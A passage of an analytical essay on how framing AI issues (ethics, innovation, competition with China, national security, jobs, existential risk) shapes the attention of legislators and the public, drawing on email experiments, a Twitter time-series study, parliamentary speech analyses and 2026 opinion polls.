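It may matter whose story an email tells. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five similar trials about drug and alcohol problems, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails. Lawmakers' offices clicked more often when senders told a story about themselves, but not when the story was about somebody else. Williams's arrest was not the sender's own story, so an email from Williams himself might have done better.

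The AI experiment gives campaigners reason to think that an ethical argument can get legislators' attention. It doesn't show what happens after the click, which may have come from an assistant rather than the legislator. The two frames did equally well, but few legislators had a settled view on AI at the time. Legislators who have since voted on AI bills, or heard from companies that oppose those bills, may be harder to interest in the frame they dislike.

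### Does Congress follow the public?

In the study of Twitter messages from 2017 to 2019 that provided the counts of congressional frames, Daniel Schiff also examined whether politicians adopt the frames that the public uses. Schiff compared Congress's messages about AI week by week with 4.9 million public messages tagged #AI and 5,773 *New York Times* articles.

One test related the number of messages the public posted to the number Congress posted in the same week. The table shows how many more messages Congress posted when public messages rose by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary fluctuation.

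| Frame | Average congressional messages a week | Extra messages | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages about AI | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition with other countries | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

A comparison within one week cannot show who posted first, so Schiff added a second test, called vector autoregression. It predicts each week's congressional messages (C) from the previous two weeks of messages by Congress, the public (P) and the newspaper (M):

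C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + p₁P(t−1) + p₂P(t−2) + m₁M(t−1) + m₂M(t−2) + error

Here t is the week, and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data. If p₁ and p₂ are reliably different from zero, knowing what the public posted helps forecast what Congress will post, even after accounting for what Congress and the newspaper did earlier. Schiff found this pattern for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics or competition. The public's messages accounted for 9% to 10% of the variation in congressional attention to AI. Congress had little or no effect on the public in either test.

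One group's posts can predict another's without causing them. If Google announces a new product on a Friday, enthusiasts may post about it at once and members of Congress the following week. The equation would then attribute the members' posts to the enthusiasts, even though both groups were responding to the announcement. Schiff warns about this and describes the results as only limited evidence of causation.

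Schiff concludes that the public has no special role in drawing attention to the ethics of AI, which is a stronger claim than the first table supports. The estimate for ethics is smaller than the one for innovation, but both are uncertain, and a rough calculation suggests that chance could easily explain the difference. People who used the hashtag #AI were also unrepresentative of the public. Many probably worked in technology or followed it closely, and only about 5% to 8% of their messages concerned ethics.

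Over the three years, the share of Congress's messages about AI that used the ethics frame rose from almost none to about half, while the share of the public's messages that did so barely grew. The competition frame rose from almost none of Congress's messages to about a quarter. Politicians must have taken both frames mostly from sources other than Twitter users, such as experts, advocacy groups, officials and newspapers.

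### Parliaments before and after ChatGPT

Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Politicians Talk AI*, studied speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. They used software to find patterns in the transcripts and then read the material. In all four legislatures, politicians talked far more about AI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. Their emphasis still differed. Americans stressed defence, Singaporeans focused on economic innovation and training workers, and members of the European Parliament emphasised ethical rules. The Swiss said relatively little, mostly about regulation.

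Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found much less change in the European Parliament. They examined the stories told about AI in parliamentary documents between 2020 and 2024, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from CAIS, the German research centre where Goldmann works. These stories stayed largely the same after ChatGPT's release: AI was promising, politicians could govern it, and Europe needed coordinated rules.

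The two studies are compatible, because politicians can discuss a subject more often and still say the same things about it. ChatGPT was what Kingdon calls a focusing event. Its popularity put AI on every parliament's agenda at about the same time, but the frames politicians used depended on their countries' existing concerns.

The results also show that how much legislators discuss an issue can be a poor guide to whether they pass a law. Concern about ethics and regulation rose in both Congress and the European Parliament. The Parliament had a 2021 proposal to amend and pass, while Congress still has not passed a general law on AI safety.

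### What makes people say they would act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would make Americans take action on AI, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They come from the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which campaign or advise on AI policy, and from Blue State, a campaign agency. They want the public to press for rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

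An October 2025 survey asked 1,063 people to compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the strongest and weakest of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling every message important, which Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales allowed.

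Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. A simpler explanation may be that many people think extinction is unlikely, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did.

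The ranking is believable, partly because it is unwelcome to people who worry about extinction. But three messages are a small sample of a theme. One odd message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the overall score for mental health. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a politician. People in discussion groups cared a great deal about their jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme might therefore lead to fewer letters to Congress than its score would lead one to expect.

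The group's plan also depends on a second step, in which they hope anger about chatbots and children will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that could later reduce the risk of catastrophe too. They admit that this anger might lead only to age limits. There is some evidence for both outcomes in California, where youth groups supported SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk, but the state's law on companion chatbots is much narrower.

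### Effects on support for a policy

A frame can change what people want the government to do. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of what AI does to the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Entman's definition of framing predicts this kind of effect, since the description of the problem also influenced which remedies people supported.

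*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a climate experiment with 1,654 people. Some read a letter from an imaginary person or child in the future, and others read a factual report. The letters made almost no difference to support for climate policy, rated on a seven-point scale, and had no detectable effect on donations to a tree-planting charity.

Studies of people who choose to hear a message are less useful because those people may already agree with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard on extinction from AI. Beforehand, 93% already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the talk, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%.

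### National security in the polls of 2026

Governments have relied heavily on national security to justify AI policy. Michael Horowitz's experiment is still one of the clearer tests of how that frame affects opinion. In it, Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons after reading about foreign programmes.

Most polls from 2026 ask people to choose between policies and do not test the effect of framing. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78% (AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). Support was lowest for national security tests of the most capable models. The security frame may be less popular than others, but the gap could also reflect differences in the policies described and the kinds of answers offered.

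Polls about the race with China seem to contradict each other:

- RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for dominance.
- In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Overall, 43% called this extremely or very important and 22% not too important or not at all.
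- Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters, forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

The same person could give all of these answers, since someone may want the country to be ahead but refuse to give up safety rules for it. Politicians will therefore find support for a race if they ask only about leadership, but support for rules if they ask about the trade-off.

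*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured trade-offs better by asking people in seven countries to choose between sets of rules whose features varied, which let researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was clearest for military AI, where one might have expected a security frame to favour national control.

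The security frame may work best on particular groups. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. That may be more useful than a high average score to someone who needs Republican votes in Congress.

### The distance from opinion to law

Public support for an AI off switch has not been enough to get a law through Congress. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems (AI Policy Institute), but six months later the AI Kill Switch Act had not become law.

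One reason is that people can support a policy without caring much about it. In Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country survey, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Politicians have little to fear from voters who agree with a proposal but will not base their vote on it, and a company that expects the proposal to lose it money will lobby harder than those voters. A frame that moves AI up this ranking could therefore affect policy more than one that raises already high support by a few points.

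Researchers also cannot easily study the audiences for some important decisions. The officials who shut down Fable and Mythos in June 2026 had to convince a handful of colleagues in about a day. Nobody could have randomly assigned those colleagues different descriptions of the danger, and a survey of 10,000 citizens reveals little about what persuaded them.

Jacobson and colleagues came closer to studying policy by comparing frames, amendments and votes on state bills, but they had only a few cases, all of which passed. Researchers could go further with the 7,300 legislative offices that Schiff and Schiff emailed. The emails were assigned at random, so comparing the AI bills that the legislators later sponsored would show whether a story had any effect beyond the click. The effect of a single email would probably be too small to detect, and a sponsored bill may never lead to funding or inspections.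 New York City has had a law on biased hiring software since 2021, but it helps applicants only if someone checks that employers carry out the audits.
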